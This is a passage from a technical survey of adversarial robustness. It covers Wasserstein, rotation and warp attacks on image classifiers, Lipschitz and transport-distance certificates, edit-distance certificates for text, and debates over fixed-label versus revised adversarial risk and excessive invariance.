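Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) present a stronger attack in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*. It first searches for a misclassified input near each image, then divides the images' probability among the inputs it found so as to cause the most errors within the budget. Earlier attacks moved all of an image's probability to a single place. With a root-mean-square budget, the new attack lowered accuracy more than the earlier ones on every network tested, so the accuracies that Bai and colleagues measured may well be too high.

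Le and colleagues also prove that worst-case loss and worst-case error rank classifiers in the same order only if the loss is essentially a count of errors. With cross-entropy, a classifier that makes no errors under attack can have a higher worst-case loss than one that is almost always wrong. Barely right and barely wrong answers have almost the same loss, so a few very confident correct answers can decide the comparison. They found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that the two criteria rank in opposite orders.

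Attacks give only upper limits on a network's accuracy under an average budget. For a Lipschitz network, the certified radii also give a lower limit, because the adversary must perturb each image by at least its certified radius to flip it. The largest LipNeXt network of Hu and colleagues certifies 81.7, 68.6 and 55.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images at Euclidean radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. Suppose the perturbation needed to flip each image is only the largest of these radii at which the network certifies it, or zero if it certifies the image at none of them. If the adversary starts with the images that need the smallest perturbations, an average budget of 36/255 lets it flip all the images not certified at 108/255 and about a third of the rest, which leaves 35 per cent of the test images correct. With a budget of 36/255 per example, at least 81.7 per cent stay correct.

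## Rotations, shifts, warps and moved pixels

A certified radius holds for one measure of distance, and nearly all the radii above use the Euclidean norm of the pixel changes. An adversary can rotate, shift or warp an image in a way that a person barely notices but that moves it far outside the radius.

When a vertical line of 16 white pixels in a black image shifts sideways by one pixel, 16 pixels turn from white to black and 16 others turn from black to white. The change has Euclidean length √32 (about 5.66), which is 13 times the usual test radius of 108/255, even though each unit of brightness has moved by only one pixel.

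| Change to the line | Largest change to a pixel | Euclidean length | Average distance the brightness travels, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by 1 pixel | 1 | 5.66 | 1 |
| Shift by 10 pixels | 1 | 5.66 | 10 |
| Shift a tenth of the brightness by 10 pixels | 0.1 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Erase the line | 1 | 4 | undefined |

The last column is a transport distance within a single image. It is undefined for erasing the line, because transport can only move brightness, not remove it.

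Shifting a one-pixel-wide line sideways by ten pixels changes the image by the same Euclidean distance as shifting it by one, since the old and new lines don't overlap in either case. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) similarly reports that as common changes to images grew larger, transport distance rose roughly in proportion but Euclidean distance did not.

A larger Euclidean radius would not help. Erasing the line changes the image by a distance of 4, so a classifier guaranteed to give the same answer within 5.66 of the image with the line must also give that answer for a blank image.

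### One classifier and two distances

Brau and colleagues define certificates for any distance, not only those that come from norms. For two classes, the certified radius is still the margin divided by K, the Lipschitz constant under the chosen distance.

The small example shows how much the choice matters. Let x be the horizontal position of the white line in an image of 31 by 31 pixels, with columns numbered from −15 to 15. For class +1, x is between 1 and 3, and for class −1 it is between −3 and −1. When x is not a whole number, two neighbouring columns share the line's brightness. The score is the sum of each pixel's brightness times its column number, divided by 16. This equals the average position of the brightness, which is x.

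If the brightness moves an average distance of d, its average position changes by at most d. The score is therefore 1-Lipschitz in transport distance, and a line at position 1 has a certified radius of one pixel. In the Euclidean norm, the same score has a Lipschitz constant of about 17.3, because pixels near the left and right edges have large weights, so the certified radius of the line at position 1 is only 0.058. The classifier is fragile by that measure, since an adversary can flip its classification by brightening the left half of the image without changing any pixel by more than 1.6 levels out of 255.

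### Rotations and shifts

Small rotations and shifts are enough to fool ordinary image classifiers, as Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) showed in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of roughly 10 per cent of the image size in each direction, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. They searched this range in three ways:

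- The grid search tries 5 shifts in each direction and 31 angles, or 775 combinations in all.
- The gradient search starts from a random combination and takes 200 steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
- The third method draws ten random combinations and keeps the worst.

The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks, in per cent.

| Dataset | Unchanged images | One random transformation | Worst of ten | Gradient search | Grid search |
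|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 73.3 | 79.8 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 20.1 | 62.7 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 47.8 | 63.1 | 31.4 |

A single random transformation raises the CIFAR-10 network's error rate from 7 to 39 per cent, so these failures can occur without an adversary. Trying ten random transformations causes more errors than the gradient search on all three datasets, even though it requires no access to the network's internals.

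Gradient searches work well for finding pixel changes that fool a classifier, and for a signed distance function a single gradient step gives the shortest attack. Rotations and shifts have only three numbers to adjust, but Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss has many low peaks as these numbers vary, and a search that always climbs gets stuck on one of them. The angles that fool a network often form several separate ranges, so a network may misclassify an image rotated by 10 degrees, classify it correctly at 15 and misclassify it again at 20.

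Rotations and shifts cause errors even when the whole image stays in the frame. When Engstrom and colleagues surrounded the images with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view, grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 15.4 per cent on ImageNet.

Training against pixel changes gave little or no protection. A CIFAR-10 network trained on attacks in the maximum norm kept 6.0 per cent accuracy under grid search, compared with 2.8 per cent for the ordinary network. On MNIST, the same kind of training made the network more vulnerable, and grid search cut its accuracy from 98.7 to 1.2 per cent. Shifts account for most of the difference between the two MNIST networks. Under shifts alone, the trained network kept 34 per cent accuracy and the ordinary one 90 per cent, while the two were about equally accurate under rotations alone. When Engstrom and colleagues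 combined pixel changes with rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up.

Training on transformed images works better. On CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts during training raised accuracy under grid search from 2.8 to 58.9 per cent. Training on the worst of ten random transformations raised it to 69.2 per cent. Using a wider range of transformations in training and taking a majority vote over several randomly transformed copies of each test image raised it to 81.5 per cent. On ImageNet, the best combination reached 56 per cent. The grid leaves gaps of 1.5 pixels and 2 degrees in which other transformations may still succeed, so these figures are not certificates.

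### Smooth warps

A warp moves different parts of an image by different amounts. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu et al., 2018) describes such an attack. Each pixel of the new image copies its brightness from a nearby point of the original, and a flow field records the offset to that point. If the point falls between pixels, the attack takes a weighted average of the four pixels around it.

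The attack uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, to find a flow field that minimises the sum of two terms. The first is large until the network gives the wrong answer that the adversary wants. The second adds up the differences in movement between neighbouring pixels, which keeps the warp smooth. The attack succeeded on 98.8 and 99.6 per cent of images against two CIFAR-10 networks, and on at least 99.95 per cent against three MNIST networks.

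These success rates were not measured at a fixed budget, because the attack penalises roughness without limiting it. The penalty is also zero for a shift of the whole image, however far, because every pixel moves by the same amount.

Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) do set a limit in *ADef*, counting an attack as successful only if no pixel moves more than 3 pixels. Their method treats the right class's lead over a rival as approximately linear in the flow field, calculates the smallest field that would close the gap, smooths it and applies it. It repeats this until the network misclassifies the image, which took between four and seven rounds on average.

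| Network | Attacks that succeed | Average size of the warp, in pixels | Average largest change to a pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, network A | 99.9% | 1.20 | 0.75 |
| MNIST, network B | 99.5% | 1.08 | 0.77 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 98.9% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 99.8% | 0.56 | 0.19 |

On ImageNet, the pixel that moved farthest in each image had to move no more than about 0.6 of a pixel on average, in images more than 200 pixels wide. But the largest change to a pixel value was about 25 times the 2/255 that researchers commonly allow in the maximum norm. Most of the movement occurs along edges, where a small shift crosses from dark to light.

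The evidence on whether training on pixel attacks protects against warps is mixed. Xiao and colleagues report that their warping attack stays effective against networks trained this way, but on MNIST, Alaifari and colleagues' attack succeeded on only 6.7 and 20.4 per cent of images against two such networks. Their method relies on gradients, so it may have missed warps that would have worked. This is likely, since Engstrom and colleagues fooled a similarly trained network on about two thirds of the MNIST digits with simple shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction.

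Training on warps did not protect against pixel changes. Alaifari and colleagues trained two MNIST networks on their own warps, and a standard pixel attack then succeeded on every image.

### Brightness moved within an image

In *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) proposed transport distance as a budget for attacks on single images. They first divide each image by its total brightness. A budget of 0.1 then lets the adversary move 10 per cent of the brightness by one pixel, or 1 per cent of it by ten pixels. Such a budget covers small shifts, rotations and distortions, as well as many changes that no simple transformation produces.

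Wong and colleagues' attack alternates between changing the image in the direction that raises the loss and replacing the result with a nearby image within the budget. Finding the nearest such image exactly was too slow, so they approximated it. They also let brightness move only within a 5-by-5-pixel square. With a budget of 0.1, the attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7 to 3 per cent.

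Wu, Wang and Yu (2020) showed in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* that a budget one twentieth as large is enough. The approximation in the earlier attack often returns an image well inside the permitted distance, leaving part of the budget unused. In one test, the correct result was 0.5 from the starting point, but the approximation stopped between 0.27 and 0.44.

Wu and colleagues search over transport plans instead of images, adjusting how much brightness moves from each pixel to every other pixel. They keep a plan within the budget by penalizing each unit of distance, and they find the right penalty by bisection. The table gives the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network from the earlier study under each attack.

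| Budget | Earlier attack, original settings | Earlier attack, best settings | Exact method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 93.0% | 89.9% | 30.3% |
| 0.003 | 89.5% | 78.3% | 5.6% |
| 0.005 | 85.7% | 65.6% | 3.4% |

The new attack also keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. The earlier one did not have that limit, so the comparison understates the difference. On the first 100 ImageNet validation images, a budget of 0.005 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 7 per cent.

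These results cast doubt on the defences that Wong and colleagues reported. Their network, trained on their own attack, kept 76 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.1. Wu and colleagues tested a network trained with this older method against three attacks, and it kept only 41.2 per cent at 0.005. Training with the attack from Wu and colleagues raised this to 56.8 per cent. Wong and colleagues also attacked a network with certificates in the maximum norm, and its accuracy fell only from 66 to 61 per cent at a budget of 0.1. Since they used the weaker attack, the true loss may be much larger.

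A small transport budget can still allow a large Euclidean change. A CIFAR-10 image of average brightness has a total brightness of about 1,450, so a budget of 0.001 lets the adversary move 1.45 units of brightness by one pixel. The absolute changes then add up to at most 2.9. Because no value can change by more than 1, the squared changes also add up to at most 2.9, and the Euclidean length of the change can be as high as 1.7, four times the usual test radius of 108/255.

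### Transport within an image and between classes

Wong and colleagues use optimal transport to compare an image with its altered copy, where the transport distance measures the movement of brightness across pixels. Their adversary has a per-example budget. The defeat theorem of Cranko and colleagues instead uses transport distance to compare two whole classes, with probability moving through the space of all possible inputs.

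The two can be combined, because the defeat theorem holds for any cost function that limits how far scores can differ, including the transport distance between images. In the version of the small example with the white line, images with lines at x and x′ are |x − x′| apart, so the transport distance between the classes is 4, as before. The adversary can 0.1-defeat a learner whose scores are 1-Lipschitz in this distance by again shrinking the inputs, which here means moving the lines towards the centre by 1.86 pixels on average. Changing the measure of distance therefore changes which movements use little of the adversary's budget, but a large enough budget still defeats the learner.

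### What the attacks imply for Lipschitz networks

These experiments tested ordinary networks, networks trained on attacked images, and networks certified by a method other than a Lipschitz constraint. The measured accuracies are therefore weak evidence of how often a Lipschitz network would fail under the same attacks. A Lipschitz network might do better, because its scores cannot change sharply over a short Euclidean distance.

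A one-pixel shift of the white line has length 5.66 whichever network receives the image, so a certificate for a radius of 0.42 doesn't cover it. Testing is needed to find out whether the shift changes the network's answer. The failure of adversarial training on pixel changes to protect against shifts on MNIST suggests that a Lipschitz constraint might fail too, but the two defences are different and may not be equally robust to shifts.

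### Certificates for angles and shifts

A Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm can still help certify a range of rotations or shifts if one evaluates the network at several points in that range.

Suppose the small example has a second coordinate that is 0 for every input, and the adversary rotates inputs about the origin. The score is the first coordinate, so it is 1-Lipschitz. A rotation by an angle θ moves the input by 2|x|·sin(θ/2).

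1. The certified radius is |x|. The movement stays below this for every angle under 60 degrees, so one evaluation certifies all rotations up to 60 degrees in either direction.
2. At 60 degrees, the score has fallen to half its original size. A second evaluation there gives a certified radius of |x|/2, which covers another 28.9 degrees.
3. With a third evaluation at −60 degrees, the certificate covers every rotation up to 88.9 degrees in either direction.

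The true limit is 90 degrees, where every score is zero. Further evaluations can bring the certificate closer to that limit but never beyond it. In this example, the angle that changes the answer is the same for every input, even though the certified Euclidean radius varies from 1 to 3.

For images, this method needs a fine grid. Shifting the white line by a fraction s of a pixel changes the image by 5.66·s. If a network certifies a radius of 108/255 at every point of the grid, each evaluation covers shifts of up to 0.075 pixels in either direction. Covering sideways shifts of up to 3 pixels then takes 41 evaluations. An image that is equally sensitive to vertical shifts would need more than 41 × 41 = 1,681 evaluations to cover both directions, and including rotations would multiply that number again.

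Engstrom and colleagues used a grid that is too coarse to certify their whole range. With gaps of 1.5 pixels between neighbouring shifts, a point on the line can be up to 0.75 pixels from the nearest grid point, which is a Euclidean distance of 4.24. A certificate would require either many more evaluations or scores that change less when the image moves.

### Blurring the image first

One way to make scores change less under small movements is to blur the image before it enters the network. A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, the blur is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm, so a 1-Lipschitz network with a blur in front is still 1-Lipschitz.

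If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 pixels, the white line spreads over several columns, and its old and new positions overlap after a shift.

| Change to the line | Euclidean length without blur | Euclidean length after blur |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by 1 pixel | 5.66 | 0.48 |
| Erase the line | 4 | 1.39 |

Without the blur, shifting the line by one pixel changes the image more than erasing the line does. With the blur, the change from the shift is about a third as large as the change from erasing the line, so a classifier can guarantee the same answer for the shifted line without also giving that answer for a blank image.

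Blurring helps less as the line moves further, because the overlap shrinks, and at 3.3 pixels the shift again changes the image as much as erasing the line would. A wider blur helps with longer shifts but removes more detail. Even a standard deviation of 2 pixels turns one-pixel-wide vertical stripes and horizontal stripes into practically the same grey, so no Lipschitz score of reasonable size could distinguish them.

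### Certificates in transport distance

Wong and colleagues argue that transport budgets pose a fundamental obstacle to existing certification methods. Many of these methods calculate the lowest and highest value each pixel can take and pass these intervals through the network. Even a small transport budget lets the adversary turn any one pixel fully black or white by exchanging brightness with its neighbours. The intervals therefore run from 0 to 1 at every pixel, as if the adversary could change every pixel this much at once, and the resulting certificates guarantee nothing.

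A Lipschitz certificate doesn't use intervals, so it avoids this obstacle. Moving m units of brightness to other pixels changes the image by a Euclidean length of at most √2·m, because at worst one pixel loses all of it and one other pixel gains it. Different pixels are at least 1 apart, so the cost of the move is at least m. Hence

certified transport radius ≥ certified Euclidean radius / (√2 · total brightness).

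For a CIFAR-10 image of average brightness and a Euclidean radius of 108/255, this gives about 0.0002. The guarantee is valid, but it is only a fifth of the lowest budget that Wu and colleagues tested. It is also loose for long moves, because the formula treats brightness moved ten pixels as if it had moved only one.

*Wasserstein Smoothing* (2019) uses a form of randomised smoothing to certify robustness directly in transport distance, and presents this as the first certified defence designed for that measure. Brau and colleagues explain why smoothing is a Lipschitz method. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input, a suitable transformation of each class's share of the vote is 1/σ-Lipschitz, however erratic the original classifier is.

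To use transport distance instead, one can describe a change by how much brightness crosses each border between neighbouring pixels. If brightness moves only in horizontal and vertical steps, the transport distance equals the smallest total flow that produces the change. This total is the 1-norm of the flows, so adding noise to the flows and applying a known 1-norm certificate gives a certified radius in transport distance. *Wasserstein Smoothing* reports significantly better accuracy under attack than a baseline network.

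*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) applied this kind of smoothing to time-series classifiers, with less encouraging results. The smoothing gained some accuracy against small attacks but offered no reasonable defence against perturbations of around 0.06. The paper reports limited success in both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

A transport certificate must also have a finite radius. In a 32 by 32 pixel image, brightness can move at most about 44 pixels, from one corner to the opposite one. A budget of 44 is therefore enough to turn any image into any other with the same total brightness, so a classifier that assigns these images more than one label cannot guarantee that radius for any of them.

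### Edit distance for text

Text has no pixel values to change slightly, so researchers need another distance. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) notes that this distance satisfies all the axioms of a metric, which makes it a sound basis for Lipschitz constants.

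Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) use Levenshtein distance in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* to train text classifiers with a method called LipsLev. A network's layers turn characters into sequences of vectors, to which the original Levenshtein distance doesn't apply, so LipsLev extends the distance to such sequences. It bounds how much each layer can stretch this extended distance and divides the layer's output by that bound, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz.

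One evaluation then gives the number of edits that are certified not to change the answer. In a two-class problem, for example, each edit can lower the score by at most 1, so a score of 2.5 guarantees that no two edits can change the answer. LipsLev works for convolutional networks, which process a text through short overlapping windows, and is about 10,000 times faster than earlier ways of verifying text classifiers.

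The certified radii are small. On AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, LipsLev certifies correct answers for 38.8 per cent of texts against one edit and 13.9 per cent against two. Text length also limits them. If no text has more than n characters, at most n edits turn any text into any other, so a classifier that gives more than one answer cannot certify any text against n edits.

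Edit distance also does not reliably track meaning. Replacing "big" with "large" takes four edits and changes little, while replacing "now" with "not" takes one and can reverse a sentence's meaning. A certificate for two edits therefore covers the change that can reverse the meaning but not the one that barely affects it.

Current language models largely lack these guarantees because of their attention layers. In 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

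## Perturbations that change the true class

Replacing "now" with "not" can change a text's correct label. A classifier that changes its answer to match is right, but most robustness tests count the change as an error because they use the original label however far the input moves.

### The fixed-label premise

The adversarial loss of Cranko and colleagues keeps each input's original label. Pydi and Jog note that adversarial risk has no universally agreed definition. The most common definition treats an attack as contamination of the data, which also keeps the original label.

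In the small example, suppose the adversary subtracts 4 from every positive input and leaves the negative ones unchanged. Both classes are then uniformly distributed between −3 and −1, and the classifier with score f(x) = x always predicts −1. If the labels stay fixed, half of these predictions are wrong, and no classifier can do better. But an input of −2 is typical of class −1 wherever it came from. If the correct label depends on the input the classifier receives, all the predictions are correct.

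This doubt applies especially to the transport adversary, which aims to make the classes coincide. Cranko and colleagues write that their adversary gradually turned digits into "credible observations of the other" class. If a 1 has become a credible 3, a learner that labels it a 3 has a high loss even though the label fits the altered picture. Without human labels for the attacked digits, we cannot tell how much of the loss at the largest budgets comes from such pictures.

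A transport attack can also succeed without changing any true class. In the small example, multiplying the inputs by 0.069 keeps each one on its own side of 0. If the true class is the sign of x, the learner's failure to do more than barely distinguish the classes is genuine. Scaling images towards a fixed image by the same factor, however, produces pictures that are 93 per cent the fixed image, and a person would probably see nothing else in them.

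### Definitions that exempt changes of class

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, judge perturbations against a reference classifier g, which for pictures is usually a person. A perturbation within the budget counts against a classifier only if three conditions hold:

- The classifier agrees with g on the original input.
- g gives the same answer for the original and the perturbed input.
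- The classifier's answer for the perturbed input is different.

The revised adversarial risk is the share of inputs for which the adversary can find such a perturbation. The table applies both definitions to the small example, where g is the sign of x. It compares the scores x and x − 0.5, both of which label every unperturbed input correctly.

| Budget per example | x, fixed labels | x, revised | x − 0.5, fixed labels | x − 0.5, revised |
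|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

With fixed labels, the two scores look equally bad at budgets of 1.5, 2 and 4. The revised definition shows that only the second has a misplaced boundary, so it misclassifies inputs between 0 and 0.5.

The choice of definition also matters for the long-running dispute over whether robustness conflicts with accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the two goals are inherently in tension, and prove that they conflict even in a fairly simple setting. Suggala and colleagues reply that the conflict disappears under their definition if g is the most accurate rule possible. When risk is measured by wrong labels, g has the lowest possible error without an attack, by assumption. Its revised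 adversarial risk is zero because the definition excludes every perturbation that changes g's answer. No classifier can beat g on either measure, so minimising their sum does not reduce accuracy.

With fixed labels, the same conclusion requires a margin condition, which is that the most accurate rule's prediction must stay constant within the budget of every input, except on a set of probability zero. Suggala and colleagues tested this on two squares of points separated by a gap of 2, deliberately mislabelling 30 per cent of the points in each square. Robust training reached the unavoidable error of 30 per cent for budgets up to 1 in the maximum norm, but the error could be higher for larger budgets.

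A classifier's revised adversarial risk depends on which rule or person serves as g. In the earlier example with one strong number and 300 faint ones, the most accurate rule uses all of them, so small perturbations often change its answer. If that rule is g, its revised adversarial risk is zero, because any perturbation that changes its answer also changes the true class by definition. If g is a person who notices only the strong number, the same perturbations count as attacks, and accuracy and robustness conflict again. Suggala and colleagues accept that there is a trade-off whenever g is not the most accurate rule. Their theorem therefore settles the dispute for images only if human judgement is also the most accurate way to predict the labels.

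Robust training can still be necessary under the new definition. Suppose each input is a long list of numbers, of which only a few vary and the rest are always zero. Ordinary training never adjusts the weights on the numbers that are always zero, so these weights keep their random starting values. Suggala and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can be as accurate as possible and still have a revised adversarial risk of at least 95 per cent, because the effects of many tiny changes to the unused numbers add up.

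Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, replace the single budget with a separate region for each input. They require a classifier to keep its answer for an input x at every point closer to x than to any input of the other class. In the small example, the region for input 1 is every point above 0, and the region for input 3 is every point above 1. They prove that a classifier can meet this requirement for every input without losing accuracy, by giving each point the label of the nearest possible input. No equally accurate classifier can have strictly larger regions around all inputs.

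Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, start from the same nearest-input rule. They require the classifier to label each input correctly and to keep that label throughout the largest ball around the input in which the rule's label stays the same. In the small example, the score x meets this requirement everywhere, while x − 0.5 fails it for every input in class +1. They also show that for some distributions with well-separated classes, a uniform radius that is only slightly too large makes the best robust classifier disagree with the most accurate one on half of all inputs.

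Since nobody knows the full distribution of images, Chowdhury and Urner base their practical version on the training set. They give each example a radius of at most half the distance to the nearest example with another label, so that balls with different labels cannot overlap. The later version of their paper, *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022), also recommends choosing the radius from the data. All these regions assume that an unseen input has the same true class as the nearest known input, but people may disagree.

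### Why an owner may still want the original label

Suppose a bank's machine reads the amounts on cheques, and a thief changes a 1 to a 7 before the scan. A machine that outputs 7 reads the altered cheque correctly, but the bank pays the wrong sum. The bank cares about the amount the customer wrote, and fixed-label risk measures how often the system gets that amount wrong.

This defence makes the contamination view coherent, but it changes what we can infer about the classifier from the risk. If the alteration is complete, as in the small example after the shift by 4, no classifier can recover the original label, and the bank needs another remedy, such as paper that shows tampering. Fixed-label risk measures how much harm an adversary can do, while revised risk measures how much of that harm a better classifier could prevent.

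Fixed labels also take much less work to use, because every test set already has them, whereas the revised definition requires someone to judge the perturbed inputs. If a classifier is right on the original inputs, the two definitions agree as long as no perturbation within the budget can change the true class, so the fixed-label test is adequate at small enough budgets.

### Certificates that extend past a change of class

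A classifier can also fail by keeping the same prediction when a perturbation changes the true class. In the small example, the score x + 0.5 labels every input correctly and has a certified radius of 1.5 at input 1, compared with 1 for the score x. But the larger radius extends to −0.5, and perturbed inputs between −0.5 and 0 belong to class −1, so the classifier mislabels them. In general, if the true class changes at distance d from a correctly classified input, a valid certificate for any radius above d proves that the classifier is wrong somewhere within that radius.

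Certified robust accuracy counts the larger radius as an improvement. The revised risk defined by Suggala and colleagues doesn't count the error either, because it excludes every perturbation that changes the true class, whether or not the classifier's prediction changes to match.

This failure is called excessive invariance. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained to resist norm-bounded perturbations were more prone to it than undefended ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examined it in detail on MNIST.

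Their automated attack starts from a test digit and searches images of other digits, which it may rotate or shift slightly, for the closest match. It then moves the test digit towards that match within a budget. One version limits how many pixels change, and the other limits how much each pixel changes, on a scale from 0 to 1. They made 100 examples with each version. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor, under the same kinds of limit.

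Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70 per cent of the raters agreed on a label other than the original. The raters agreed unanimously on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90 per cent agreed on each of the other two. The table shows how often the automated attack succeeded and how often two networks agreed with the new human labels.

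| Change allowed | Attacks that changed the human label | Undefended network agrees with people | Network trained on attacks of 0.3 agrees with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (26 on average) | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The agreement figures cover only the successful attacks, which means about 55, 21 and 37 images. The counts for the first row are slightly off, because Tramèr and colleagues report 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without a consensus, which add up to 107 rather than 100. The robust network did worse than the undefended one in every row, but the undefended network was also wrong about most of the images in the second row, so robust training made an existing weakness worse.

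Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network certified in the maximum norm. It provably keeps the correct original label on 87 per cent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automated examples of that size, its answers matched the original labels 96 per cent of the time and the human labels 63 per cent of the time. The researcher's handmade changes within the same budget altered the human label on 88 per cent of digits, and the network agreed with people only 12 per cent of the time. In both cases, the disagreement is as large as the share of digits that people relabelled, as one would expect from a network that keeps its original answer. The result does not depend on how the certificate was obtained, so a Lipschitz certificate of the same size would have the same defect.

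The experiment also tests the nearest-example assumption. Yang and colleagues found that the closest MNIST training images of different digits are 0.737 apart in the maximum norm. Chowdhury and Urner's rule sets each image's radius at half the distance to the nearest image of a different digit, so every training image has a radius of at least 0.369. But people gave new labels to 21 per cent of the test digits after automatic changes of 0.3, and to 26 per cent after changes of the same size made by hand. If these test digits are typical, the rule would require a classifier to keep many labels that people would change. MNIST has few images that lie between digits, but people still recognise such images as one digit or another.

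This gap in the data also explains how a network can be too invariant and still score well on ordinary tests. Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of bright pixels helps predict an 8 in MNIST, although it has little to do with being an 8 in general. A classifier can rely on such a feature under large perturbations without making more errors on the test set. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with the human labels more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

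Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another. They prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as classifying perfectly, because a nearest-neighbour classifier that used it would make no mistakes. They conclude that training for robustness within a given norm cannot prevent both kinds of error. A classifier that avoids both can still exist, but the training goal does not guarantee one. In the small example, the score x makes neither kind of error, even though ordinary distance is not aligned there, since 1 is as far from −1 as from 3.

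Current Lipschitz networks certify radii that are probably too small for this failure to matter much on photographs. In two ImageNet pictures, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple and a hermit crab with a strawberry. The changes had Euclidean lengths of 19 and 22, whereas the largest radius in the LipNeXt paper's ImageNet results is 1. However, covering a smaller object takes a smaller change, so the safe radius varies from picture to picture.

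### Where people stop seeing the original class

On CIFAR-10, people begin to have trouble recognising the original class at a budget that researchers routinely use. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that classified 73.7 per cent of test images correctly under AutoAttack with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network.

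The three people gave the original label for about 64 per cent of these images on average. Bartoldson and colleagues assume people would label all the remaining 7,371 correctly, which puts human accuracy on the whole attacked test set at 90.5 per cent. They classify 727 images as invalid, meaning no person recognised the original class with high confidence and at most one of the four raters named it. For 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, and the others showed no clear object.

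| Images included | Best network's accuracy under attack | Estimated human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.7% | 90.5% |
| Without the 727 invalid ones | 79.5% | 96.5% |

The estimate relies on only three human raters, all from the research team, and some images may have been unclear before the attack. Human accuracy on the attacked images was about 25 per cent lower than on the originals, which implies that people also misclassified more than a tenth of the originals. Those errors would account for three to four of the 9.5 percentage points by which people fell short. On the other hand, the attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might make more images invalid.

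Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from networks of different sizes and predicted that accuracy under this attack would level off near 90 per cent, regardless of computation and data. The match with the human estimate suggests a common cause, but both figures are uncertain and the causes could differ.

Zero error is theoretically possible on CIFAR-10 at this budget, because the separation that Yang and colleagues measured allows a classifier to keep every original label. On about 7 per cent of the test images, however, the classifier would have to keep a label that people can no longer see in the attacked version. For the about 280 images that look like another class after the attack, keeping the original label would be excessive invariance.

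Changing every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74. This is about four times the largest standard test radius for Lipschitz networks on these images, 108/255, so current certificates may mostly stay within the range where people agree on the label. Huster and colleagues' construction would certify most training images at a radius of 2.29, which is too large to support the same conclusion. If a classifier reached that radius, part of its certified accuracy could well come from labels that no longer fit the perturbed images.

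### Following the gradient towards the other class

If an attack on a classifier really turns the input into a member of another class, one can regard the result as a counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have to be different for the answer to change. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022) claim in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* that attacks on certain Lipschitz networks are explanations of this kind. They train the networks with the transport loss described earlier, which combines the difference between class means with a hinge term.

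Their theory concerns the ideal solution f of this training problem. Let x be an input of class +1 and z its partner in class −1 under the optimal transport plan for that loss.

1. The ideal score falls by the full distance between partners, so f(x) − f(z) = ‖x − z‖.
2. Because f is 1-Lipschitz, it can fall that far only by falling with slope 1 all the way along the straight line from x to z.
3. The gradient at x therefore has length 1 and points directly away from z, so z = x − t · ∇f(x) with t = ‖x − z‖.
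4. If f separates the classes correctly, the line crosses the boundary at a distance of exactly f(x) from x.

The shortest attack and the path to the other class then start in the same direction. In the small example, the gradient is 1 and matching equal quantiles pairs x with x − 4, so following the gradient for a distance of 4 turns class +1 into class −1. Cranko and colleagues' adversary also works by compressing an optimal transport plan, so its attack is much the same movement that the other paper uses as an explanation.

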